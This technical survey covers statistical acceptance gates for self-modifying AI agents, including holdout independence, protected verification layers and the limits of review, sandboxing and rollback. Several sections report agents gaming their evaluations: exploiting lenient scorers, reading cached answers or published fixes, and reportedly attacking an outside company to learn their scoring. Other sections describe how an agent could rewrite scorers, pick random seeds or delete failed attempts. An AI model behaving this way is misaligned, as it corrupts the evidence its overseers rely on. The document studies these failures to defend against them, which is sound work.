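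$$\Pr(\Delta\le 0\text{ and accept})=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\Delta\le0\}\,\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\mathcal{G})\big]\le\alpha.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\Delta\le 0\}$ equals 1 if the candidate is no better than the incumbent and 0 otherwise. The proposer may try thousands of edits, study every failure and submit the luckiest result. Its methods affect how often it finds a useful edit, but they can't raise the probability of accepting an edit with $\Delta\le 0$ above $\alpha$. The theorem in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which covers an agent choosing from a pool of candidates, likewise assumes that the material used for evaluation is separate from the material used to generate the edits.

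Keeping training and test data in separate files doesn't ensure this independence. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, calls a holdout "a promise about unavailable information" and describes breaking that promise in a project on recordings of live music. Each row of his data was a pair of performances, and no pair appeared in both training and test. But the same performance could be paired with one recording in training and another in test, so the system had already learned from some of the recordings in its test.

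Some cached features also came from the leaked split. The project eventually deleted 1,120 derived files, although some of those had a different fault. An integrity check had missed the leak because it compared a stored value with a recomputed one, and the two matched because both came from the same contaminated calculation.

Information from the test data can also reach the candidate through someone who reads the results. Suppose a person or an agent reads in a test report that the system confuses two songs, and adds a feature to distinguish them. The test labels have then shaped the candidate, even though no training run used them. Meiklejohn points out that deleting the result or asking a different agent to rerun the script doesn't undo this. The recordings can still be used to test a system that inherits no choice from that report.

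### What "fixed" covers

An agent's behaviour depends on its model's weights, its prompt, the code of its tools, its memory and its settings. Changing any of these during the test produces a different candidate, and this can happen without the designer's knowledge. For example, if another company hosts the model and updates it under the same name halfway through, the two halves of the test measure different agents.

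Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEvolver*, describe a system in which an agent revises eight kinds of component while it works, including tools, skills, workflows and memory, but leaves the underlying model unchanged. They warn that an evaluation may refer to a version that the agent has since replaced. Their system therefore stores the exact contents of each version it admits and rejects different contents under the same version label. The label identifies the version that ran, but the proposer may still have seen the tasks.

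Memory needs particular care because an agent may write to it during the test. An agent that takes notes after every task starts task 500 with notes from the previous 499, so its results depend on one another and the agent itself changes during the test. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* points out that resetting the memory once at the start removes the influence of earlier history but does not by itself make the later records independent. To avoid this problem, the designer can restore the same memory before each task. But if the claim is about an agent that learns as it goes, a whole sequence of tasks has to count as one observation.

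Decoding settings control how the model chooses each word, including how much randomness it uses. Retry rules determine what happens after a failed attempt. A candidate with an even chance of success on every attempt scores 50 per cent with one attempt and 75 per cent if the evaluator reruns each failure once. The higher score is fair if the agent will also get a second attempt in normal use and the incumbent had one in the test, but misleading if someone added the second attempt after seeing the failures.

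The guarantee concerns a comparison, so the designer must also fix the incumbent and the scorer. If someone makes the scorer more lenient after reading the answers, the change may favour the version whose answers prompted it. The designer must fix the sample size and decision rule too. A designer might add tasks after a candidate narrowly fails a test at the 5 per cent level, then apply the same test again. This gives a worthless edit two chances to pass and may raise its probability of passing to as much as 10 per cent. Choosing between two statistical tests after seeing both results has the same effect.

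### A trained model or the way of training it

The designer must also decide whether to test a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) or the procedure that trained it. To test a procedure, Wu and colleagues require repeated training runs instead of new examples.

Neither certificate implies the other. A procedure that is better on average can still produce a poor checkpoint, and a procedure no better than the old one can produce an excellent checkpoint by luck. Suppose a team trains ten models at a new learning rate and tests the best one on new examples. The result is sound evidence about that model. Using it as evidence for the learning rate would repeat the error of the best of twenty, because the team selected that run for its success.

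Likewise, a test can show that an agent's revised prompt is better than the previous one, but showing that the agent is good at revising prompts would take many separate revisions, each starting from conditions representative of those in which the agent will work.

### Separating the search from the test

Choosing a candidate on some data and confirming it on other data is a much older practice than self-editing agents. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presented an influential version for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from the rewards that follow. One of its examples used real data on which advertisements to show website visitors. The user sets a minimum performance and an error probability $\delta$, and the algorithm may return a policy below the minimum with probability at most $\delta$.

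They explain the danger with two policies. If the algorithm tests both on all the data and returns one that passes, it makes an error whenever either test does, so the error rate can reach $2\delta$. A realistic search covers far more than two policies, so their algorithm uses a fifth of the data to find a single candidate and tests only that candidate, once, on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

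The search uses the training data and the size of the test set to predict the lower bound that the test will calculate, and it looks for a policy likely to pass. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because knowing the pass mark reveals nothing about the test data. With little training data, the search often overfits and chooses a policy that is predicted to pass easily but that the separate test then rejects.

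Keeping the data separate is harder when the algorithm runs repeatedly. Thomas and colleagues wrote an incremental version called Daedalus, which discards its test data whenever it adopts a policy. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound on Daedalus's total error over $k$ rounds from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$.

For their experiments they used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps the old test data. The first test helps determine which policy runs next, and that policy generates data that shape the next candidate. The algorithm then judges the new candidate partly on the data from the first test, so its estimates may be biased. They accepted this because they expected the bias to be small and the extra data to be valuable. In their trials, which covered only three problems, the error rate stayed below 0.6 per cent, against a permitted 5 per cent.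 *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), which extends this line of work to changing environments, also reuses old data in practice, although it recommends new data for every test in principle.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), extended the idea from poor performance to any harm that a user can measure. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. The algorithm must satisfy

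$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the solution that the algorithm returns and $g$ measures the harm, with values above zero counting as unacceptable. As in the earlier method, one part of the data selects a candidate and the other tests it, and the algorithm may return no solution.

One test of the Seldonian algorithm used a simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes, in which the policy calculates insulin doses before meals. A standard algorithm often returned policies that increased episodes of low blood sugar, even though its objective penalised them. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data. Later work listed in Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* covers corrupted training data, populations with different demographics and machine-checked proofs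 of the guarantees.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They trained three small models to be helpful while keeping a harmfulness score below a limit. During training they used a stricter limit, because repeated evaluation on the same data makes a candidate look more likely to pass than it is. They then used a test on separate prompts to decide whether to release the model. Another trained model produced the harmfulness scores, so the guarantee applies to harm as judged by that model. The test also approximates the average score as normally distributed, although they describe an alternative that uses Hoeffding's inequality.

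An acceptance gate must compare the candidate with the incumbent, so a fixed minimum score doesn't quite suit it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the same split to put a lower bound on the improvement over a baseline policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses rejection sampling to filter the actions of candidates that would fail a Seldonian test. This can make an otherwise unsafe model usable, but the guarantee then covers the model together with its filter.

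### The protocol of the Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues apply this separation to a system that keeps modifying itself. The 2026 revision of their paper sets out five steps:

1. Propose candidates and, if useful, screen them on development data.
2. Select one candidate. Freeze its configuration or checkpoint, the incumbent, the score, the sampling rule and the statistical test.
3. Open a numbered confirmation attempt and record the error probability allotted to it before revealing any results.
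4. Collect the paired results. Adopt the candidate only if the test passes and the versions about to be used match the versions tested. Otherwise keep the incumbent.
5. Record the outcome, including failed and interrupted attempts, and continue from whichever version is now in use.

If a round produces several promising candidates, each needs its own attempt, or they need a test designed to judge them jointly. Cryptographic hashes can meet the matching requirement in the fourth step. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it would almost certainly change if the file did.

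They demonstrated the protocol on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. After removing duplicates, they divided the images into 49,977 for training, 13,769 for development, 49,968 for confirmation and 12,804 for a final audit. They first trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, for 90 passes through the training images. In each of two rounds, they made three copies of the incumbent and trained each for another 20 passes at a different learning rate, with one copy keeping the old rate as a control. The copy with the highest development accuracy became the candidate, provided it beat both the incumbent and the control.

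The design came from revising an earlier experiment, which used shorter training and produced no gain on the development images. That experiment was stopped without the confirmation data being opened. Using its failure to revise the plan was legitimate because the revision couldn't have drawn on any confirmation result.

For each attempt, they drew 25,000 images at random from the confirmation pool, with repeats allowed, and applied the exact paired sign test.

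| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Development gain (points) | +11.69 | +0.43 |
| Confirmation gain (points) | +11.95 | −0.02 |
| Images only the candidate got right | 3,941 | 401 |
| Images only the incumbent got right | 954 | 405 |
| Permitted error probability | 0.025 | 0.0083 |
| Decision | Adopt | Keep incumbent |

Chance alone would almost never produce a result as strong as the first ($p \approx 10^{-427}$). Selection barely inflated the development gain, because the real difference between the candidates was large. In the second round the differences were small, and the development gain disappeared.

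The second test would have confirmed a real gain of 0.43 points, the size seen in development, about nine times in ten. With 806 disagreements, the candidate needed about 438 wins to pass, or a gain of 0.28 points. The audit also suggests that the real gain was smaller than 0.43 points, since the rejected candidate led its parent by only 0.04 points on the audit images, with 224 wins and 219 losses.

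The certificate for the accepted gain establishes only that the new checkpoint beats its parent on the confirmation pool, not that the lower learning rate caused the gain or would help in another training run. In the audit, accuracy rose from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent, but the control, which trained for just as long at the old rate, reached 68.8. About 3.4 of the 12 points therefore came with further training alone. The run's one acceptance and one rejection show that the protocol can be carried out, but they are too few to estimate its error rate.

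In this case, training and development took about four hours on one graphics card, while each confirmation took about 32 seconds. Confirmation would take much longer for an agent that needs several minutes for each task.

### Results that no longer count as certified

The revised paper also withdraws the certified status of several gains reported in earlier experiments. Wu and colleagues now call exploratory a run of 40 proposals on ImageNet-100 in which the system adopted changes in rounds 6 and 21. For round 21, they took the plotted average gain, 0.606 on a scale from −1 to 1, and assumed that it came from 10 or 12 independent observations. Hoeffding's inequality then gives lower bounds between −0.34 and −0.23 for the gain, which do not support adopting the change.

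On CIFAR-10, another set of images, the average gains were 2.35 points over 25 pairs of training runs and 2.22 points over 30. The original graphic had acceptance labels, but all the displayed lower bounds were negative. Hoeffding's margin for 30 pairs is 45 points even at the 5 per cent level, so a gain of about 2 points could not pass. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the displayed bounds also stayed below zero with up to 19 pairs. On CIFAR-100, a related image set, an earlier gain of 5.51 points was measured against a different baseline, and the matched comparison gives a gain of 1.54 points.

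These edits may still have been useful, and a different valid test, chosen in advance, might have certified some of them. Checking this now would require the original paired results, the test declared at the time and a record of which version the system used next.

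## What must lie beyond the agent's reach?

Such records and the test itself are useful as evidence only if the agent couldn't have altered them. Wu and colleagues use the term "protected verification layer" for everything the agent must not be able to bypass or rewrite. It includes the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the statistical test's code, and the record of how much of the permitted error the run has used. Their guarantee assumes that this layer carries out the declared rule correctly. Nobody can check this from the scores alone, because an agent that has rewritten the scorer can produce whatever scores it needs.

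The agent can breach the boundary by reading or by writing. If it reads test data, those data become part of the history $\mathcal{G}$ that shapes the candidate, which can then fit the test even though the test runs exactly as declared. If the agent writes to the evaluator, the reported number may no longer be the declared score, even if the candidate was never exposed to a test task. Comparing files before and after a test can expose an altered scorer, but reading is harder to detect because it leaves the files unchanged.

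### From the tasks to the installed version

An agent that can read the holdout can, in the extreme case, produce a candidate that contains the answers. With write access, it can change the answers or remove the tasks it fails. If it solves 600 of 1,000 tasks and deletes 200 of its failures, its success rate rises from 60 to 75 per cent without any change in ability. *EvoSkill v2* (2026), which describes a system that writes reusable instructions for an agent, warns that a run corrupted in either way looks the same as a run that worked. That system fixes the split between training and test tasks before it writes any instructions, and the machine that writes them receives only training material.

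A gate that draws its test from a larger pool must also protect the draw. Programs usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the method can work out the whole sequence. An agent that knows the seed and can study the pool can concentrate on the tasks that will come up. If an agent can set the seed, it can try many seeds and keep the one whose tasks suit the candidate. This repeats the error of picking the best of twenty candidates, except that the agent is picking among samples. Wu and colleagues froze the candidate first, then drew their confirmation images with the operating system's random generator.

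Reading the scorer's code is less harmful than reading the answers, provided that the code contains no test data. A candidate written by an agent that has read the scorer is still independent of freshly drawn tasks, so the guarantee holds for the score that the code computes. But the code may differ from what the designer meant, and an agent that can read it may find and exploit the difference. With write access, the agent can make the scorer return 1 for every task it attempts, and the statistical test will then give near certainty about a score that no longer measures performance. *MELD* (2026), which describes a team of research agents, restores its protected scoring files before each validation so that no alteration can carry over.

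The agent may know the decision rule, but it must not be able to change the permitted error, the sample size or the stopping point. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), an agent revises its own instructions, skills and checklists, while the acceptance rules, permissions and instructions for selecting a candidate stay fixed. If the designers want to change the decision rule, they need a separate argument that the new rule is valid.

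The record of past tests matters because each test uses up part of the permitted error. If a restart reset the counter before each test in the ImageNet-100 run, every candidate would be tested at the first one's level of 2.5 per cent. Twenty worthless candidates, tested independently at that level, would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one adoption. An agent that could delete its failed attempts would gain the same advantage. Wu and colleagues therefore require the record of error allotments to survive a restart. The agent can safely read the record if every test draws new data, but reading it can leak information if the same holdout is reused.

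An agent that controls the switch for installing a new version can install one without passing the test. Even when the gate controls the switch, it may install something other than what it tested. An installation script might pick up a newer prompt, or the agent might edit a tool after the test. Because the certificate covers only the tested version, the gate should hash every component it tests, including the prompt, tools, memory and settings, and check the hashes at installation. In the ImageNet-100 run, the accepted weights had the same hash as the model used to start the second round.

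Matching hashes don't guarantee matching behaviour, since an agent's code could check whether it is running in a test and behave differently if so. Some systems also change the tested version during installation by design. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a language model that writes small changes to its own weights. The gate tests each change as an add-on to the current weights. The system then merges each adopted change into the weights and rounds the result to a 16-bit format, so the installed model isn't exactly the tested one. The difference is probably tiny, but testing the merged, rounded weights would remove the doubt.

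### Indirect leaks

A candidate has to see the test tasks to attempt them, so it can leak them through a memory file, a log or a message over the network. Designers usually run the candidate in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files, cut off its network access, and keep the scorer outside. In one of *MELD*'s tasks, the system blanks the path to the validation data inside the container, while a scorer outside reads the real file. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) starts a fresh container for each grading request and logs the requests for later audit.

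Ordinary feedback can also reveal the test. An error message such as "expected 42, received 41" gives away an answer, and a crash report may include the task that caused it. Logs can reveal the same details if the scorer writes them to a folder that the proposer can open. If the scorer stops at the first wrong answer, its running time also leaks information, because a longer run means that the candidate got further down the list. The evaluator can prevent this leak by running every task and returning its decision at a fixed time.

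Per-task results reveal far more than a single accept-or-reject decision. If every task has a yes-or-no answer, an agent that sees which of its answers were marked wrong can work out all the correct ones. An accept-or-reject decision carries at most one bit of information, while a list that classifies each of 500 tasks as fixed, broken or unchanged can carry up to 792 bits.

Detailed feedback is useful during development, so *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) provides it on validation tasks and withholds it on separate test tasks. The agent receives scores and full records for the validation tasks and may keep revising its candidate. It then selects one version, which the grader evaluates once on the test tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) never shows the agent any test results. A coding agent works through 20 requests on the same software, and a grader in another container runs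 hidden tests after each one.

The leak may also have happened before the run began. Language models are trained on public text, so their weights may contain the questions and answers of a public benchmark, and access controls can't remove them from the weights. The incumbent's weights often contain them too, so this doesn't automatically favour the candidate. But a new prompt could raise the score by helping the model recall published solutions, and that gain would disappear on new problems.

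### Hidden problems with visible results

Zhang and Li took 14,738 maths problems from the public dataset DAPO-Math-17K and reserved 500 as a gate and another 500 as a final test. In each generation, the current model answers 500 other problems four times and can read all its answers, including the reasoning. It can also read the remaining 13,238 problems with their solutions. Eight separate sessions then each produce a program that edits the weights. The programs run without network access, and no tool accepts the identifier of a gate problem. The system grades each candidate once on the gate and adopts the one with the largest gain, provided it is above zero.

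Over five generations, the system adopted four edits, with measured gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 percentage points. The third gain is two more correct answers out of 2,000, which a statistical gate would not have accepted. Accuracy rose by 2.50 points on the gate and by 1.45 on the final test. Selecting edits by their gate scores would produce such a difference, although samples of 500 problems are too small to measure it precisely.

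Later sessions cannot read the gate problems, but they can access each earlier candidate's score and the identifiers of the gate problems it fixed and broke. They can also load and combine earlier edits, so a session could fit the gate by joining two edits that fixed different gate problems. The reported gains don't require this explanation, but the design allows it. Withholding the identifiers would close this channel. A separate concern is contamination, because although Zhang and Li removed problems that overlapped with five other benchmarks, the model may have been trained on the DAPO problems themselves.

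Keeping the grades private doesn't remove the effect of selection either. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents work towards a public score, while the system uses a private grade to decide whether to accept a rewrite of their code. In one run, it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Because the system used the same grade to choose the rewrites, the paper relies on other benchmarks, rather than this rise, as evidence of improvement beyond the selection benchmark.

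### A holdout that did not yet exist

The working paper *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia) uses a simpler design with four files. A written contract describes the task, a locked evaluator computes the score, a script holds the code that the agent may edit, and a log lists every attempt. If the agent changes any other part of the code, a mechanical check can detect the change and count the attempt as a failure. Shin also preserved every version of the script so that others can recompute the logged scores.

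The agent looked for better ways to combine economists' forecasts of growth in the euro area. It made 661 attempts in three separate runs, using data up to 2016. Shin assembled the 2017 to 2025 holdout only after the search ended, so the agent's working folder never contained it. The scores below are forecast errors relative to those of a simple average of the forecasts, so values under 1 are better than the simple average.

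| Run | Error in the search | Error on the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

The holdout suggests that the rule from the third run fitted the earlier data too closely. It doesn't confirm the other two rules at the 5 per cent level, since their $p$-values against the simple average were 0.177 and 0.127. The test had little power because it had only 36 quarters of data.

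Shin acknowledges that the language model's training data may have included information about the economy in the holdout years. Using a model whose training ended before 2017, or waiting for new data, would avoid this problem. The written contract was also weaker than the locked evaluator. It told the agent not to combine its method with others, but encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. As gains became harder to find, the agent drifted towards other methods.

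### A boundary around a flawed scorer

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an agent that works on research problems and can propose edits to itself. Its editable *genome* contains what it may reasonably want to change, including its prompts, tools, skills and accumulated advice. The agent cannot write to the *kernel*, which holds the scorers, the hidden data, the acceptance gate and the archive of versions, because changing these would let it change its own grade. The kernel rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its files, and it records the agent's tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's reports.

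The agents' containers never included the kernel's scorers, the hidden data or the passwords. Even so, proposers exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single iteration. They were submitting research solutions, not edits to the agent, but the same could happen with self-modifications.

The goal of one task was to find the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. A proposer moved four of its network's five weights into the program as constants, and the scorer counted one parameter instead of five. In a problem about quantum error correction, the partial-credit formula scored an unconfirmed solution higher (0.813) than a confirmed one (0.80).

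The other two incidents came from a search for planets by the dimming they cause when they pass in front of their star. The scorer accepted dips in brightness of 500 to 1,200 per cent, although a dip can't exceed 100 per cent. After Ganesan tightened the rules, a proposer found two kinds of claim that still had no cap on their credit and submitted 279 of them.

Hidden data couldn't prevent this, because the same flawed rules applied to them. The first catalogue of planet claims scored 94.5 on the public data and 77.5 on the hidden data. Under the corrected rules, those scores fell to 30.5 and 21.75. New sums would not have helped in the addition task either, because the fault was in counting the parameters. Ganesan credits hidden data combined with deliberate attempts to break the scorer, using known correct and incorrect solutions. In these four incidents, the remedy was to correct the scorer.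 In two of them, the proposers' own notes or reports had disclosed the exploit, so reading those notes is an easy additional check.

A scorer can also be wrong without anyone exploiting it. In one autonomous run, an agent wrote the scorer for the problem of finding a network that sorts 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and entered the range of scores backwards. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel's validation, an adversarial audit and an independent check all missed the error because they tested whether the scorer accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked the valid ones correctly. The error did no damage because no proposer found a network with 179 comparisons, but a statistical gate using that scorer would have adopted worse networks with high confidence.

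The evidence about the boundary is limited. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a container, but didn't search the records systematically for such attempts. The gate tested only one self-modification and rejected it for doubling the cost, so the unedited system produced all the research results.

### How to count cheating

Some agents go beyond exploiting a lenient scorer. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how they were scored. Evaluators who detect cheating must also decide how to count it, and that choice can change the result more than any statistical margin.

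METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In June 2026, it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), in which it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

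| How METR counted cheating | Estimated task length | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on.

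How the gate scores cheating can also decide whether it adopts a candidate. Suppose the incumbent solves 500 of 1,000 tasks honestly, while the candidate solves 450 honestly, cheats on 150 and fails the rest. The candidate scores 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 53 per cent if the gate discards those attempts, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. Under the last two rules, it beats the incumbent's 50 per cent although it solves fewer tasks honestly. The designer has to choose the rule before the test and give the evaluator records detailed enough to detect cheating.

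## Why do human review, sandboxing and rollback not replace independence?

Many teams already review a self-editing agent's changes, confine its code to a sandbox, and roll back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. These controls reduce risk, but they don't replace a test on fresh data. The proof of the test's guarantee requires a candidate fixed before the test data are seen, a bounded loss and a protected evaluation, so each control can be judged by which of these it could supply.

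### A reviewer who has read the failures

Suppose an agent passes 140 of 200 holdout tasks. A reviewer examines ten of the 60 failures, works out what went wrong in each and asks for fixes. The agent adds ten instructions, each of which helps only with the task that prompted it. The revised version also passes those ten tasks and scores 150 on the holdout, but both versions pass 70 per cent of new tasks.

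The reviewer acted honestly, and every fix was correct. But the exact paired sign test now has ten wins and no losses, which gives $p=2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, for an edit with no real gain. The wins were certain because the reviewer chose which tasks to fix. If some of the fixes had been general and also helped on new tasks, the score would still have been 150.

In this example, the reviewer has become part of the proposer and has brought test data into the candidate's history. Excluding the ten tasks doesn't restore a random sample. The old version failed all ten, so its pass rate on the remaining 190 is 74 per cent instead of 70.

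A reviewer who never sees holdout results causes no such problem. The reviewer can read the edit, study failures on development data and demand many revisions before the candidate is fixed. The guarantee holds after any such review.

The reviewer can also have a veto after the test. Adoption then requires both a pass and an approval, so for any fixed candidate that is no better than the incumbent,

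$$\Pr(\text{pass and approval})\le\Pr(\text{pass})\le\alpha.$$

A reviewer's veto may block some useful edits, but it can't raise the probability of a false acceptance. If the reviewer can also adopt a candidate that failed the test, that probability depends on how often the reviewer is wrong.

### How often reviewers are wrong

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 directly measure that error rate. In one relevant experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. According to a summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex, while labelling the code as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect.

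Most of the other studies measure attention or attitudes. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60 per cent longer for complex code, but their eye movements did not indicate a more thorough inspection. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't assess how many the reviewers found.

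In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61 per cent said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. If doubts remained, 44 per cent would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 per cent who would block a human-written one.

Records of actual reviews are less reassuring. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes to public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half, and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments per review in the last tenth than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality, and the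 agents may have improved.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes to open-source AI research software less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchange 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code, which is evidence that they have not stopped paying attention.

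Even careful reviewers disagree about which changes are correct. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 35 professional developers judged 189 software patches, and the five judgments collected for each patch all matched for only 62.4 per cent of them. In a much smaller study, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), three of the researchers rated 52 machine-written patches, and the wording of the rating instructions was a main cause of their disagreements.

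A team could measure its own reviewers' error rate by giving them edits whose effects it already knows. That would be another statistical test, with edits as the sample, and its result would apply only to edits of the same kind. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that when researchers tried nine automated patch checkers on output from a different repair tool, several types of checker performed worse than before. Of 1,988 patches that had passed the available tests, only 83 were correct. An agent that keeps changing itself may likewise start to produce edits unlike those used to measure the reviewers.

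### What a sandbox can hide

A sandbox can supply part of the protected evaluation by keeping answers out of the agent's reach. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), an agent without special isolation cheated in 19 of 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, which raised its measured success rate from 50 to 65 per cent. The agent could download the published repair or, even without network access, find it in the project's version history, which included later changes.

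*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives a similar example from several months of running loops that revise prompts for contract review and other work. Some agents found files of cached results that contained the expected answers, and passed all 47 cases in one suite. In a sandbox with no tools or cached files, the pass rate was 68.1 per cent.

A sandbox controls what an agent can reach during a run, but it can't separate a candidate from data that its proposer has already learned from. If we ran the reviewer's revised agent in a perfect sandbox, it would again pass 150 of the 200 tasks, because the ten added instructions are part of its prompt.

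A sandbox can also bound the loss, provided that the same restrictions apply in normal use. However, isolation may change the set of tasks. *Arctic-SWE* excluded tasks that could no longer be graded under isolation, along with a few other defective ones, so its results apply to the remaining 483 SWE-bench Verified problems.

### Undoing an edit

Rollback doesn't supply any of the three conditions. In the example, it would remove the ten instructions and restore the version that passed 140 tasks, but the reviewer would still know what those tasks contained. The next candidate could reflect that knowledge, so a test on the same holdout would have the same fault.

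The decision to roll back is also a test, and it can remove a good edit or keep a bad one. Suppose a team installs every edit and restores the old version only if the new one does worse on 100 fresh tasks. The two versions disagree on ten of these tasks, and the new version wins each disagreement with the probability shown.

| True effect of the edit | Chance of winning a disagreement | Probability that the team keeps the edit |
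|---|---|---|
| Gain of 2 points | 60% | 83% |
| No effect | 50% | 62% |
| Loss of 2 points | 40% | 37% |

This procedure keeps most of the worthless edits and more than a third of the harmful ones, and it removes one useful edit in six. Wahi's system similarly keeps an edit if the pass rate on training cases doesn't fall. Testing on more tasks would lower these error rates, but showing that they are below a stated limit would still require a valid statistical test.

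A faulty scorer can trigger rollback too. In one of Wahi's examples, an edited prompt led the agent to return correct answers as a list, but the scoring program expected a different format and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding software handled the crash, the run either stopped or scored zero, which caused the system to discard a good edit.

### Tests that the agent writes

An agent often writes the tests used to decide whether to keep its own change. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents add features to software in stages and usually stop when their own tests pass. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, 52.9 per cent passed the hidden tests when the agent's final self-test passed, compared with 47.9 per cent when it failed, so the self-test was a poor predictor of the hidden test results. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) suggests one reason. It found that agents produce the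 outward structure of a test far more reliably than the logic that checks whether a result is right.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, give a mathematical limit for any gate that relies on evidence visible to the agent. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of that evidence when the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and $P_-$ its distribution when the candidate is worse. The gate accepts whenever the evidence falls in some set $B$. It wrongly rejects a candidate with probability $1-P_+(B)$ and wrongly accepts one with probability $P_-(B)$. The sum of these error rates is

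$$1-\big(P_+(B)-P_-(B)\big)\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If that distance is 0.2, the error rates add up to at least 0.8. A gate that wrongly accepts only 5 per cent of bad candidates must then reject at least 75 per cent of sound ones.

The inequality applies to evidence from any source. Fresh tasks help because the results of good and bad candidates differ more as the number of tasks grows. An agent that writes its own tests can make good and bad candidates look alike, even unintentionally, if the tests contain the same mistake as the candidate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality doesn't prove an agent's own evidence is always useless.

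In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, four language models wrote tests from a software specification alone, and the researchers ran them on a correct program written by people and on incorrect programs for the same request. The results give a rough idea of how useful this approach is in practice. The last column is the share of test suites that failed the correct program plus the share that passed an incorrect one.

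| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed an incorrect program | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 1.19 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 0.96 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 0.74 |

A gate that accepted or rejected programs at random would have a sum of 1. Only the GLM-5.2 suites look clearly better than that. The figures for incorrect programs come from just 7 to 20 software projects per model, so the sums are imprecise.

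### The SEAL experiment

Guo and colleagues also studied agents that revised their work and their tests together. Seven language models wrote programs, called policies, to play Atari games. Each run began with a weak policy and a set of tests, and the model could rewrite both in each of ten rounds. The researchers measured the policy's true score in games the model never saw, under altered conditions such as controls that sometimes repeated an action.

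Seven models and five games gave 35 final policies. All 35 scored at least 0.70 on the models' own tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, yet 15 did worse than random play. Six of those 15 were in Pong, where they scored $-21$ and random play scored $-20.7$. The difference is tiny, but $-21$ is the lowest possible score, so these policies lost every game without winning a point. Their scores on the models' own tests ranged from 0.83 to 1. Some of the discrepancy may be due to the altered conditions, which the models didn't know about and so couldn't have included in their tests.

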